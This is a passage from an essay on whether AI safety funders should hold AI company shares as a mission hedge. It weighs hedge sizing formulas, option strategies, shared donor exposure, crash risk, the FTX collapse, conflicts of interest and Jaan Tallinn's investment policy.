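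The correlations were low. Across US industries, revenue growth had a correlation of 0.21 with share returns, and of 0.04 once the market's part was removed from both. Chip shares were the closest match to an AI industry, but between 2008 and 2021 their correlation with test scores was 0.17, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their correlation with the growth in models' computing power was 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the S&P 500. A simple basket of AI shares could therefore reach a correlation of about 0.3 at best, and 0.5 was a guess at the limit for a more sophisticated one. The formula should use the correlation without the market's part, and at 0.04 that gives a hedge weight of only 1.5%.

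The calculation originally put between 1.7% and 29% of the ideal portfolio in the hedge, but neither end of that range describes AI well. The low figure uses the 3% volatility of carbon dioxide emissions, because the calculation also covered other causes. The high figure assumes a correlation of 0.9, which the later data did not support. With 20% volatility for AI progress and a correlation of 0.25, the share was 10%.

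### The next dollar

Few funders start from an ideal portfolio. A donor with half of its wealth in one company must decide where to put the next dollar it gets from selling those shares. In the 2022 calculation, improving the ordinary portfolio usually did more good than adding a hedge. The hedge did better than a worldwide mix of shares and bonds only if the correlation was at least 0.25 when AI progress had a volatility of 20%, 0.3 when it was 15%, and 0.5 when it was 10%. The hedge did worse than a portfolio built from types of share that had earned unusually high returns in the past, even on optimistic assumptions.

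The ordinary portfolio did so well partly because the calculation let the donor borrow. A mix of shares and bonds has low volatility, so a donor could borrow at 2% and buy more of it until it was as risky as a single large company. Its expected return would then be 12% a year. AI shares at the same risk would earn about 8%, and a mission-correlated return of about 1% is too small to make up the difference.

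Many charities won't borrow to invest. With two-year government bonds at 4.8%, a loan would also cost more than twice what the calculation assumed, although expected returns may have risen too. For a donor who can't borrow, a hedge that earns nothing usually isn't worth holding, because it takes the place of assets with a good return. Hedging looks much better if the donor can buy AI shares that earn as much as other shares, since the only drawback is then the added risk.

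Two people on an online forum used the same spreadsheet to compare putting everything in AI shares with putting everything in the world market, and they reached opposite answers. In the spreadsheet, AI shares returned 20% a year for ten years if transformative AI came soon, and less than the market if it didn't. A dollar did ten times as much good if transformative AI came soon, and risk aversion was set to 1. On these assumptions, the AI shares did as much good as an extra return of about 2% a year.

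The reply was that this ignored *volatility drag*. Money compounds more slowly when returns swing more widely, by roughly half the square of the volatility. Suppose AI shares have the same average yearly return as the market, but a volatility of 30% instead of 15%. If the market compounds at 5% a year, the AI shares compound at about 1.6%. When the spreadsheet used a similarly reduced return, the hedge was worth about −1.1% a year.

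The reply is correct about drag, but the result depends even more on the assumption that a dollar does ten times as much good if AI comes soon. If it did 100 times as much, the hedge would be worth about 24% a year even with the drag. Putting everything in AI shares is also a poor test of hedging. In another version of the spreadsheet, the best mixture was 8.2% in AI shares and the rest in the world market, which is close to the 11% from the formula.

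### What newer data change

In 2022, AI was a small part of Google's business, and no large listed company made most of its money from selling frontier models. Now a donor can buy shares in Anthropic, and a report about OpenAI's revenue can move its suppliers' share prices. The link between AI progress and share prices is surely stronger than it was, but it is still hard to measure, partly because Anthropic's shares have traded for just over two weeks.

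*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) provides the best new measure of a company's exposure to AI. The measure, called *AI beta*, is an estimate of how strongly the company's share price moves with an index of AI use, after allowing for the market. The index is based on weekly growth in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), spending and users on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide use. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 11.4 billion tokens in January 2024 to 15.6 trillion in April 2026.

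This is close to what the formula needs. In the fifth of US companies with the highest AI betas, a typical upward surprise in AI use coincided with a 2.9% rise in the share price that week. Those shares had a weekly volatility of 7.8%, which implies a correlation of very roughly 0.37. But each beta is based on only 13 weeks of data. Chance often produces correlations of 0.3 over so short a period, and choosing the top fifth partly selects companies whose betas were high by chance. Retail had the most positive exposure of any industry, so a basket built this way would differ greatly from the AI shares that most donors own.

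The new data are less useful for estimating the volatility of AI progress. Weekly growth in tokens from short requests had a standard deviation of 14%, which would come to about 100% a year if each week were independent. Using 100% in the formula would give a hedge weight of 80%. That is far too high, because some of the weekly swings cancel out over a year, and because a safety grant doesn't become twice as useful when people use twice as many tokens. The formula should use the volatility of impact per dollar. If a 10% rise in AI use makes grants 1% more useful, that volatility is about 10%, close to the 2022 estimate.

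The hedge has become more volatile. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a 2026 article for donors, reports that shares in chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in July. Anthropic fell 24% from its first closing price to its low, then rose about 70% in less than two weeks. A volatility of 40% seems more realistic than 25% for a handful of AI companies, and a single company's could easily reach 60%.

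If the correlation has risen to 0.5 and volatility is 20% for AI progress and 40% for the hedge, the hedge's weight is 17%. If the correlation is still 0.3, AI progress is no more volatile than before and the funder hedges with a single company at 60% volatility, the weight is 5%. The case for some hedging is stronger than in 2022, but a funder would need extreme inputs to justify keeping most of its wealth in AI shares as a hedge.

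### Hedging and betting

Donors also keep AI shares because they think the market underrates AI. Keeping them for this reason is a bet, which needs a different justification from a hedge. A hedge can be worth holding even at a fair price, because it pays out when money does more good. A bet makes sense only if the shares are underpriced, in which case it makes just as much sense for an investor with no interest in AI safety.

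Both reasons fit into a longer version of the formula:

weight = (expected extra return + mission-correlated return) ÷ (risk aversion × volatility of the hedge squared).

In the original example, the mission-correlated return of about 1% justifies the 11% holding. A funder who also believes AI shares will beat the market by one percentage point a year would add another 11%, and one who expects three points would add 32%. A fairly modest opinion about share prices can therefore add more to the holding than hedging does. Trustees who say they are hedging should check how much of the holding would remain if they expected AI shares to earn the same as everything else.

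For a time, interest rates seemed to support the bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that the prospect of either good or catastrophic AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that money now, and people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. When they first made the argument, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

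A donor who believed the market was undervaluing AI could have bought AI shares with some confidence. But Anthropic has just listed at $1.5 trillion, so stock market investors are not ignoring AI now. A funder whose shares have already risen tenfold may have been right that AI was undervalued, but the market may since have corrected its mistake. The funder should reduce the bet as the market catches up, but doesn't need to reduce the hedge for that reason.

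### Whether AI shares already cost more as a hedge

Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs have a reason to own AI shares, because they, like safety funders, would be glad of extra money in a fast-AI world. If enough of them buy, the price rises and later returns fall, so every holder pays for the insurance. The idea comes from older work on innovation. *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* described a "displacement risk" in which new technology reduces the profits of existing companies and the value of older workers' skills.

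Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, applied this to AI in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). Chen wrote the outline and had AI agents produce the model and most of the text. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", in which total consumption jumps by half but the typical household's falls by a quarter, because most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Listed AI shares do well in a singularity, so households bid up their price in advance.

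If the chance of a singularity is 0.5% a year, AI shares cost 15.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 11.1 times. At 1%, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3. A risk of extinction narrows the gap, since nobody would be left to collect the dividends. Government payments to households that lose out would also narrow it.

At the 1% chance, these prices imply average returns of about 7.3% a year on AI shares and 9.9% on the others. The 2.6-percentage-point gap is the price of the insurance, and it is larger than the mission-correlated return of 1% in the original example. Households in the model accept it because a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them after the singularity. A safety funder should accept it only if its own dollar would become more than 3.2 times as useful, which is slightly above the threefold difference that already required several favourable assumptions.

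Companies with high AI betas have so far returned more than those with low ones, the opposite of what we would expect if investors had been accepting low returns in exchange for a hedge. Borri and colleagues found that the fifth of companies with the highest AI betas beat the lowest fifth by about 0.6% a week between March 2024 and March 2026, or more than 30% a year. The gap was still 0.35% a week after they adjusted for the returns on chip shares, and 0.53% after they adjusted for AI funds.

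But we can't tell from two years of returns how much investors expected and how much surprised them. If demand for the hedge grew during those years, it would have pushed prices up, producing high returns then and lower ones later. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) finds that the opportunities AI offers make companies resemble growth companies, which investors hold for lower returns, while uncertainty about regulation raises the return that investors demand.

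A funder can't tell from this evidence whether it is paying for the hedge. It could reasonably assume an extra return of zero or slightly less, but expecting the returns of the past two years to continue would be a mistake.

### Comparing the instruments

*Chip makers* sell to most of the competing AI companies, so they can profit no matter which of them builds the best model. They do worse if AI companies learn to do more with fewer chips or design their own, which could happen even while AI advances quickly.

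*AI laboratories* have the closest link to AI progress, because they sell the models themselves. But a donor who buys shares in one is mostly betting on that company, which can fall behind its rivals even in a year when AI as a whole advances quickly.

*Broad technology funds* almost remove the risk of choosing the wrong company, but they are less closely tied to AI, since much of their return depends on advertising, online shopping and the state of the economy. Most of the money in such a fund therefore doesn't help a donor whose only aim is to hedge.

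*Long-dated call options* give their owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until some date. They suit a funder who wants to sell most of its AI shares and still have a large sum if AI takes off. Suppose a share costs $100 today, its volatility is 60% and the interest rate is 4.8%. Under the standard option-pricing formula, a two-year option to buy the share at $150 would cost about $23. The funder could cut the cost to about $15 by also selling someone else the right to buy at $300, a combination known as a call spread. The table shows what $100 put into each would become, to the nearest $10.

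| Share price after two years | Shares | Call option at $150 | Call spread, $150 to $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| $150 | $150 | $0 | $0 |
| $200 | $200 | $220 | $320 |
| $300 | $300 | $650 | $970 |
| $600 | $600 | $1,950 | $970 |

A foundation that put 2% of its wealth in options and the rest in bonds could lose at most that 2% on AI. But if the option expires a month before AI speeds up, it is worthless, and the funder has to pay again for the next one. Options are also expensive when the market expects large swings. At a volatility of 25%, the same call would cost about $4.

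The plain call pays most if progress is extremely fast, when safety money may come too late to help. The call spread gives up that part of the payoff in exchange for more money if progress is moderately fast, so it fits the mission-hedging argument better.

A bank might also write a contract that pays out directly when AI test scores improve faster than expected. Even with a perfect correlation and a volatility of 25%, such a contract would have a mission-correlated return of only 3.4% a year. It wouldn't be worth buying if the bank charged more than that, and banks charge a lot for contracts that nobody else trades.

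*Interest-rate positions* are based on the argument that transformative AI should raise real interest rates. A funder could borrow for 20 years at a fixed rate, or sell borrowed bonds and buy them back after their price falls. So far, this hedge would have lost money when there was good news about AI.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. A funder who had shorted a 20-year bond that pays everything at maturity would lose about 2% on a fall of that size.

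Economists disagree about the reason. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, investors must have expected slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. In other models, AI makes shareholders richer, and they save more of the money in safe bonds. Kung and Paron's explanation, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that good news about AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

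The direction in which yields move may also depend on whether the new model is closed or open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) confirms that yields fell around releases of closed models, but finds that they rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical open-weight release. The total effect of both kinds of release is hard to distinguish from zero.

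A funder who doesn't know whether an asset will rise or fall if AI advances quickly can't use it as a hedge. That also rules out buying long-term bonds on the grounds that yields have so far fallen. If AI did produce explosive growth, rates could still rise sharply, and those bonds would lose much of their value.

### How the hedge can fail

All the hedges that use AI shares depend on the owners of today's listed companies making money from fast progress. Those owners may not make money, even if progress is very fast.

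Competition, including from free open-weight models, could pass the gains to customers. Borri and colleagues measured returns that are consistent with this. When they based the betas on the use of closed models, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 0.52% a week. When they based them on the use of open-weight models, the gap was 0.23%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If customers did get the gains, chip makers and companies that use AI heavily would lose less than laboratories.

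A government could also take over the leading laboratories. It is most likely to do so when AI looks powerful enough to matter for national security, which is also when a safety funder expects its hedge to pay off. Shareholders might receive the pre-takeover price, or keep their shares but lose the right to most of the profits, and a call option could suddenly become worthless.

Regulation is less damaging to the argument. Rules that slow AI down lower both the share price and the danger, so the funder loses money it may not need. The hedge fails if the rules limit profits without slowing progress, for example by capping prices or making companies liable for harm while a military programme continues.

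The funder may also own the wrong company. Someone who foresaw in the 1960s that operating systems would be important could not have bought Microsoft or Apple, because neither existed until the 1970s. Chen similarly argues that much of the AI capital that will displace other people's income belongs to companies that are private or not yet founded. Owning many listed companies helps only if the winner is one of them.

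In the earlier two-world example, the hedge is worthwhile only if it fails in fewer than one-third of fast-AI worlds. With a dollar doing three times as much good in the fast-AI world, the AI shares did 290 million units of good on average and the diversified fund did 220 million. If the shares end at $40 million in one-third of the fast worlds, as they do in the slow world, their average falls to 220 million units, the same as the fund's.

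Spreading the hedge over chip makers, AI labs and a technology fund lowers the chance of owning only companies that do badly. It offers little protection against a government takeover of the industry or a price war that leaves no AI company with much profit.

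## Reasons to sell AI shares

The sizing formula, which covers one funder at a time, would already have the hypothetical foundation sell more than half of its $800 million in AI shares. The case for selling gets stronger once we count the other donors who fund the same research, because many of them own AI shares too. Other reasons to sell have little to do with risk and return. A funder that owns shares in AI companies may help them grow, appear to approve of them, or become reluctant to support limits on what they do.

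### When donors own the same shares

If most of a charity's donors own the same asset and its price collapses, they all cut their grants at once and good projects lose their funding. A donor who still has money can then rescue the best of those projects, so a dollar does much more good than usual. Donors who held the asset miss this chance because they are short of money.

This is the main argument of *When to diversify?*, which treats the holdings of all donors who fund the same cause as one *combined donor portfolio*. Its example covers every donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and supplies much of the money for AI safety. If 30% of that portfolio is in one risky company, the essay estimates that owning the company's shares brings a mission-correlated return of about −10% a year (range −24% to −2%). Its estimate for AI shares as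 a hedge against fast AI progress is only +1% (range 0.4% to 3%).

A simple calculation shows where a figure like −10% can come from. Suppose the company's shares have a volatility of 60%, everything else the donors own holds its value, and risk aversion is 1. When the shares fall by 10%, the donors' total wealth falls by 3%, and each remaining dollar does about 3% more good. Impact per dollar therefore has a volatility of 30% × 60%, or 18%, and always moves in the opposite direction to the shares, which is a correlation of −1. The mission-correlated return is −1 × 60% × 18%, or about −11% a year. In general, the yearly cost of shared exposure is roughly

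risk aversion × the asset's share of the combined portfolio × the asset's volatility squared.

An AI safety donor has to weigh this cost against the hedging benefit. If AI shares have a volatility of 40% and the 2022 estimates for AI progress still hold, the hedge is worth 0.3 × 40% × 13.7%, or about 1.6% a year. If AI shares make up 30% of the combined donor portfolio, shared exposure costs 4.8% a year, so the donor's net loss is about 3.2% a year. The two effects cancel when AI shares make up about 10% of the combined portfolio.

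With the same inputs, the sizing formula also gives 10% as the best hedge for a single funder. The two figures match because both are the point where more AI shares stop helping. In a cause with many donors, that point depends on their combined holdings, so a donor who applies the formula only to their own account will hold too much if the others have already bought.

*When to diversify?* makes an exception for donors who fund one narrow cause and can find an investment that does well when their money is most useful. It suggests that an AI safety donor with fairly low risk aversion might put 20% of a portfolio in AI shares. Donors who move between causes are less likely to find such an investment, so the downside of shared exposure probably outweighs the benefit for them. The case for the exception was reasonable in 2022, when much AI safety funding came from Facebook and cryptocurrency,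 but it is weaker now that so much comes from AI companies.

Nobody has published the combined portfolio of AI safety donors, but AI's share of it is probably well above 10%. If a tenth of what Anthropic's co-founders have pledged went to AI safety, that tenth would be worth about $17 billion at the 4 December share price. In March, Hazell put the field's grants at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

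That comparison also raises the objection that shared exposure does harm only if donors cut their grants when their wealth falls. Donors with $17 billion could lose half of it and still pay for eight years of grants at $1 billion a year. If the field is short of grantmakers more than money, a crash might hardly reduce grants at all. But then a boom would hardly increase them either, so the hedge would be worth little. Most of the $17 billion is also hypothetical, and until it arrives, charities depend on a few donors who may have to cut back quickly.

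### Why a small donor may want the opposite

A large donor who sells changes the combined portfolio, but a small donor can't change it noticeably, so the small donor's best choice depends on what everyone else holds.

Suppose again that AI shares are equally likely to gain 50% or lose 30% in a year, that bonds return 5% and that risk aversion is 1. The other donors give in proportion to their wealth. A small donor has $1 million to invest for a year and then give away. In the table, 1.00 is the good that $1 million does at today's level of funding.

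| AI's share of other donors' wealth | Good done if the small donor holds AI shares | Good done if the small donor holds bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 1.08 |

If the large donors own no AI shares, the small donor does more good by buying them, because they have a higher expected return than bonds. If the large donors hold about a third of their wealth in AI, bonds and AI shares do equal good. At 60%, bonds do about 4% more good, even though they earn half as much on average, because they give the small donor money in the year when the large donors are short of it.

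The table leaves out mission hedging. In the 60% row, the AI shares would match the bonds if, at equal levels of funding, a dollar did 22% more good in the year when AI shares rose. In the 90% row, it would have to do 54% more good. These thresholds would be higher if the AI shares didn't have twice the bonds' expected return.

A schoolteacher who saves to fund AI safety, and whose job and savings have no link to AI, might do best to own no AI shares, because Anthropic's founders already hold so many. Owning none would also partly offset the holdings of large owners who can't sell yet. If those owners sell most of their shares, the schoolteacher might then do best to buy some.

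In theory, small donors should go much further than this. Their gifts are too small to run into diminishing returns, so only the average result matters to them. *When to diversify?* even mentions betting against assets that other donors own too much of. But the essay recommends only somewhat lower risk aversion for small donors. The estimates may be wrong, small accounts limit how much risk their owners can take, and the strategy would fail if every small donor followed it.

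### How likely a crash is

Shared exposure matters more if AI shares are likely to crash. In 2024, an investor warned people in AI safety that Nvidia shares had a 15% chance of losing more than half their value within a year. The investor based this estimate on option prices, which implied annual volatility of about 60%. The same investor held about half of their own share portfolio in AI companies and thought the market still underrated AI in the long run.

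The arithmetic uses the standard option-pricing model, in which returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Halving is a change of −0.69 on that scale. With a volatility of 60% and an interest rate of 4.8%, the curve is centred on 0.048 − 0.60²/2, or about −0.13. Halving is then 0.94 standard deviations below the centre, so the chance that the price ends the year at half its starting value or less is about 17%. The chance that it falls that far at some point during the year is higher, because the price can halve and then recover before the year ends.

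| Volatility | Chance of ending the year down by more than half | Chance of falling by half at some point in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |
| 60% | 17% | 32% |
| 72% | 25% | 44% |

Some readers of the warning thought 15% was too high, because an option that would pay out if Nvidia's price more than halved had a *delta* of only about 5%. Delta is the change in an option's price when the share price moves by a dollar. Traders often use it as a rough probability, but it is a poor estimate for a volatile share over a whole year. In the standard model, an option with a 17% chance of paying out at 60% volatility has a delta of only about 6%, so a 5% delta was roughly consistent with a 15% probability.

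Option prices may overstate the chance of a crash, because investors pay extra for protection against one. But Nvidia's price fell by more than half in 2018 and again in 2022.

The volatility estimate can change quickly, as it has this year. An NYU Stern V-Lab model estimated Nvidia's volatility at 46% in February (*Nvidia Corp MEM Volatility Analysis*, 2026). In late July, one-year options implied 42.4% (Amberson, *The Options Are Charging for Nvidia's Earnings, Not Its Credit Scare*, 2026). By August, traders expected the next earnings report to move the price by 5.4%, compared with an average move of 7.4% over the previous 12 quarters. Amberson saw "some complacency" in this (ORATS, *Nvidia Options Price a $280 Billion Earnings Swing*, 2026).

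Nvidia then reached a record close of $239.24 on 6 October and had fallen 36% by 17 November (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour*). On 20 November it was at $128.61, 46% below the record, and options implied a volatility of 72.2% (Options Analysis Suite, 2026, *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) IV/HV History*). If returns had followed the bell curve at July's volatility, the odds against a fall that large in 45 days would have been about 30,000 to one. Measuring from a record high makes any fall look more unusual, but hardly by that much, so the standard model probably makes crashes look too rare.

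Part of the fall had little to do with the speed of AI progress. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The shares had already dropped to $187.35 by 6 November, according to Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Volatility Skew* (2026), and they lost almost another third over the next two weeks. A funder who held Nvidia as a hedge lost that money even though there was no sign that safety work had become less urgent.

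The 72.2% figure reflects market expectations on one very bad day, before Huang returned to the job, so it would be a mistake to use it for a whole year. A volatility of 50% to 60% seems more reasonable for one large AI company, and gives an 11% to 17% chance that its shares will end the next year down by more than half. For a basket of AI companies with a volatility of 40%, the model gives about 5%, which I would double because the bell curve underestimates the chance of a crash.

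The chance of a more extreme crash is harder to judge. One of Chen's commenters reported an estimate of 10% for the chance that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value within two years. In the standard model, the chance of an 80% fall at some point in those two years would be 10% if the group's volatility were about 60%, but under 1% if it were 40%. The commenter's figure is therefore pessimistic, though not absurd for companies as young as Anthropic and OpenAI.

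AI shares can also crash while AI keeps advancing. According to calculations in the 2024 warning, spending on AI chips would pay off only if AI software earned hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years and close to $1 trillion by 2030. A sell-off could start if revenue failed to double in even one year, if there was a recession, or if interest rates rose. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall too, so moving from AI shares into other risky assets would protect a donor less than moving into bonds.

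If AI shares halved and nothing else changed, the hypothetical foundation would shrink from $1 billion to $600 million. If it kept giving 8% of its wealth a year, its grants would fall from $80 million to $48 million. If it had instead held 40% of its wealth in AI shares, it would have $800 million left and could give $64 million.

Selling would not prevent all the damage from a crash. People who have warned loudly about AI might look like alarmists, and funding cuts and bad publicity would hurt morale. Some of this would matter less if the crash meant that dangerous AI was further away. But according to an estimate in the 2024 warning, even a 50% fall in AI shares might delay transformative AI by only a couple of years, which would hardly change how much money AI safety should get.

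### The collapse of FTX

AI safety has already lost a major donor because of concentrated wealth. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX, planned to give away most of his fortune. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable programme that started in early 2022, had committed about $160 million in grants and investments by that September, including money for AI safety. On 10 November 2022 its staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

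Charities that had planned around this money had to find other donors at the same time, and funding stayed tight in 2023. Meanwhile, the need for safety work was growing, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and AI companies began to compete much harder. A donor with cash could have done an unusual amount of good that winter, as the argument about shared exposure implies.

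FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. The shares rose in value and would have been an excellent mission hedge, but FTX went bankrupt first, so the proceeds went to its creditors instead of AI safety. A funder who borrows against AI shares, or whose other assets are fragile, could lose a hedge in the same way.

A crash in AI shares would probably do less damage to grants than FTX's collapse did. Fraud at FTX wiped out the donor's fortune within days, whereas a foundation whose AI shares fell by half would keep half their value. FTX also failed for reasons unrelated to AI progress, so nothing offset the loss, while some crashes in AI shares would come with slower progress and less need for funding. FTX is therefore close to a worst case, and we can't estimate from one case how often donors with concentrated wealth fail.

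### What selling gives up

A funder that sells may miss a very large gain. In 2024, a defender of AI shares estimated that AI companies made up about 5% of a stock market index and would make up more than half if transformative AI arrived. If the other companies lost half their value, AI shares would become about ten times as valuable relative to the index. A safety funder that held the index would then have a tenth of the money it could have had by holding AI shares, in the scenario where it most wanted money.

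This argument is now much weaker. A group of companies can outperform an index only by becoming a larger part of it. Leaving aside new listings and new shares, a group that starts at 5% of the index can beat it by a factor of 20 at most, while one that starts at 30% can beat it by a factor of about 3.3. In a more recent breakdown, AI developers and the companies that supply their hardware and infrastructure made up nearly 30% of one S&P 500 fund. A donor who sells AI shares and buys that fund still has a lot invested in AI and gives up far less potential gain than in 2024. A single company could still do much better than the rest, but holding its shares for that reason is a bet on the company rather than on AI as a whole.

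A donor who wants less AI than an S&P 500 fund holds could buy an equal-weighted fund, which puts the same amount into each company and so holds less of the largest ones. Funds that buy small companies or companies outside the United States also hold less AI, though one European fund had almost 4% in ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips. Foreign shares also give some protection if the dollar falls. Bonds give the most reliable protection for grants due in the next few years.

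### Whether shareholders speed up AI

Buying a company's shares raises their price a little, and selling them lowers it a little. A higher price lets the company raise the same amount of money by issuing fewer shares, and makes it easier to buy other companies and pay staff with shares instead of cash. Investors who think slower AI development would be safer therefore have a reason not to buy shares in AI companies, and to sell any they own.

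Investing in a large listed company has little effect on its size. *When to diversify?* cites an estimate that a dollar invested in an average listed US company makes the company about $0.03 larger, and says the effect is probably smaller for the biggest companies. By that estimate, the foundation's $800 million makes AI companies at most $24 million larger. Anthropic received about $91 billion from its offering alone.

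In a comment on *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, a reader calculated that investors would have to give up around $10 billion to cut the largest technology companies' output by 1%. The reader expected the money to do more good elsewhere and wasn't sure the cut would help at all. Supporters of divestment reply that one sale can encourage others, citing the campaign against apartheid South Africa. But no campaign on that scale exists for AI, and a foundation that sells quietly won't start one.

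Even a small harm can outweigh the benefit of a hedge if the benefit is also small. In the original sizing example, a hedge of $110 million was worth roughly $560,000 a year to a foundation with $1 billion. At $0.03 of growth per dollar invested, the same hedge makes AI companies up to $3.3 million larger. If each extra dollar of AI company does as much harm in a year as 17 cents of safety grants do good, the harm cancels the hedge's benefit. The threshold is higher for the biggest companies, because investors affect them less. A funder who thinks AI companies are extremely harmful could reasonably skip the hedge for this reason, but most of the case for selling has to rest on other reasons.

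Some investors look for assets that would gain from fast AI progress without helping it. Gallium and germanium are examples, since mines produce them mainly as by-products of other metals and can't easily increase supply when prices rise. Buying and storing them might make AI hardware slightly more expensive, but AI companies' costs would barely change and the metals earn no income. Holding them therefore seems to help investors feel consistent more than it hedges their risk.

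Early private investors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn funded Anthropic directly, so how much they sped up AI depends on whether others would have invested in their place. They changed little if another investor would have provided the same sum on the same terms, but they were responsible for everything the money bought if nobody would have. Investors who bought new shares in Anthropic's November offering also funded the company, while those who bought shares on the Nasdaq the next day paid other investors.

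An early investor's money has already had most of this effect, and selling the shares now doesn't take that money back from the company. The acceleration argument is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid a new private investment than to sell an existing one.

### Conflicts of interest

A funder that owns AI shares loses money if governments restrict AI companies. Suppose a campaign group asks the hypothetical foundation for $2 million, and the grant would raise the chance of a strict new law by one percentage point. If the law cut AI share prices by 20%, the foundation would lose $160 million, so the grant carries an expected loss of $1.6 million on top of the $2 million. If the foundation held only $200 million in AI shares, the expected loss would be $400,000.

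Trustees who have watched an endowment grow for years may find reasons to doubt a law that would make AI safer but lose them money, even though a mission hedger shouldn't, in principle, mind that loss. One member of an online forum for effective altruists admitted to feeling happier when their investments rose 3% than when they heard that advanced AI was much further away than they had thought.

The bias could affect people who own no AI shares. A charity that hopes for money from Anthropic's staff might avoid publicly supporting a pause in AI development. A grantmaker with several clients might stop recommending such advocacy to any of them to avoid annoying one. Outsiders could dismiss safety groups as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders, whether or not the money had influenced the groups.

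These are predictions, and I know of no study that compares the grants of funders who own AI shares with those of funders who don't. Such a study would be difficult because people who invest in AI companies may have been more optimistic about them from the start. Still, we would not trust a tobacco shareholder to judge an anti-smoking law impartially, and the sums here are larger. For a foundation that owns listed shares and funds work on AI policy, the risk of biased judgment seems a better reason to sell than any effect selling would have on the companies.

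Moving the shares into a foundation or a *donor-advised fund* would help even without a sale. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that receives an irrevocable gift now and pays grants later on the donor's advice. After either transfer, the owner can't profit personally from the shares, which was Moskovitz and Tuna's aim when they transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. But a donor may want billions to give away almost as much as billions to spend, and whoever runs the nonprofit now has a reason to hope that Anthropic's shares rise.

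Disclosure would cost less than selling shares. Safety groups could publish how much of their money comes from people who work at AI companies or have much of their wealth in them, and funders could publish their AI holdings. Readers could then allow for bias. A foundation could also let people without AI wealth decide its policy grants, or set aside a fixed budget for such grants so that a proposal to regulate AI companies doesn't compete directly with the endowment.

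Betting against AI companies would reverse the bias. A funder who profits when AI shares fall might exaggerate the dangers of AI or support bad rules because they hurt the industry. A funder who holds bonds instead has much less financial stake in whether AI companies do well or badly.

### Tallinn's policy

Jaan Tallinn has defended the opposite approach, to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", for three reasons. Well-known founders of AI companies raise money easily, so Anthropic would probably have started with ordinary venture capital if he had refused to invest. He gives more when he is richer. And his giving is needed more in worlds where AI advances faster, which is the premise of mission hedging.

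The first reason is the most open to dispute. A critic argued that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without its first backers, especially if people worried about AI risk had refused to support it. Tallinn replied that it could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a higher valuation. He thought its founders chose investors like him to keep venture capitalists' desire for profit from shaping their early strategy. If so, his money may have changed how Anthropic developed more than whether it existed. He accepted that investors who cared about safety might have helped the company recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure.

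Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which handles about half of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. This is evidence that he spends the proceeds on charity, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI, because his giving also depends on cryptocurrency prices.

Tallinn has called it a fair criticism that a person should act as if choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. One refusal may change nothing, but if all the wealthy people who fear AI had refused to fund new AI companies, they might have slowed the industry down. He says it isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest, though he doesn't claim to know that his investments did more good than harm.

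He also hesitated because an investment looks like an endorsement. At least one other person worried about AI risk turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for this reason, and for fear of becoming biased in the company's favour. An investor who publicly backed a company may find it awkward to criticise it later, and engineers may take the investment as a sign that the company is safe to work for. The critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before he invests, so that potential employees could read them. This would do him little harm unless founders started to refuse his money.

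Finally, Tallinn admitted that the policy doesn't work well if advanced AI arrives very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell and the money would still be locked in when it was needed. A stock market listing largely solves this problem for an early investor in Anthropic, once any *lock-up* ends (the period after a listing in which insiders may not sell). It also weakens the excuse for continuing to hold the shares. Tallinn's first reason supports buying the shares years ago, and the other two support having money in a fast-AI world, but none of them shows that a donor should still have most of their wealth in AI after the shares become easy to sell.

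Tallinn has noted that his policy resembles Moskovitz's. Each of them could defend it as a mission hedge for his own giving, but when several of the largest AI safety donors follow it, their shared exposure makes a crash so damaging for the charities they fund.

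## Selling and donating AI shares in practice

A funder who decides to own fewer AI shares may have to wait months before selling, and an individual who sells before giving can lose almost a quarter of the gain to tax. Owners of shares in Nvidia and other companies that have long been public only have to consider tax, while Anthropic's staff and early investors also have to wait for their lock-up to end. This section describes US federal tax rules because most of this money is in the United States.

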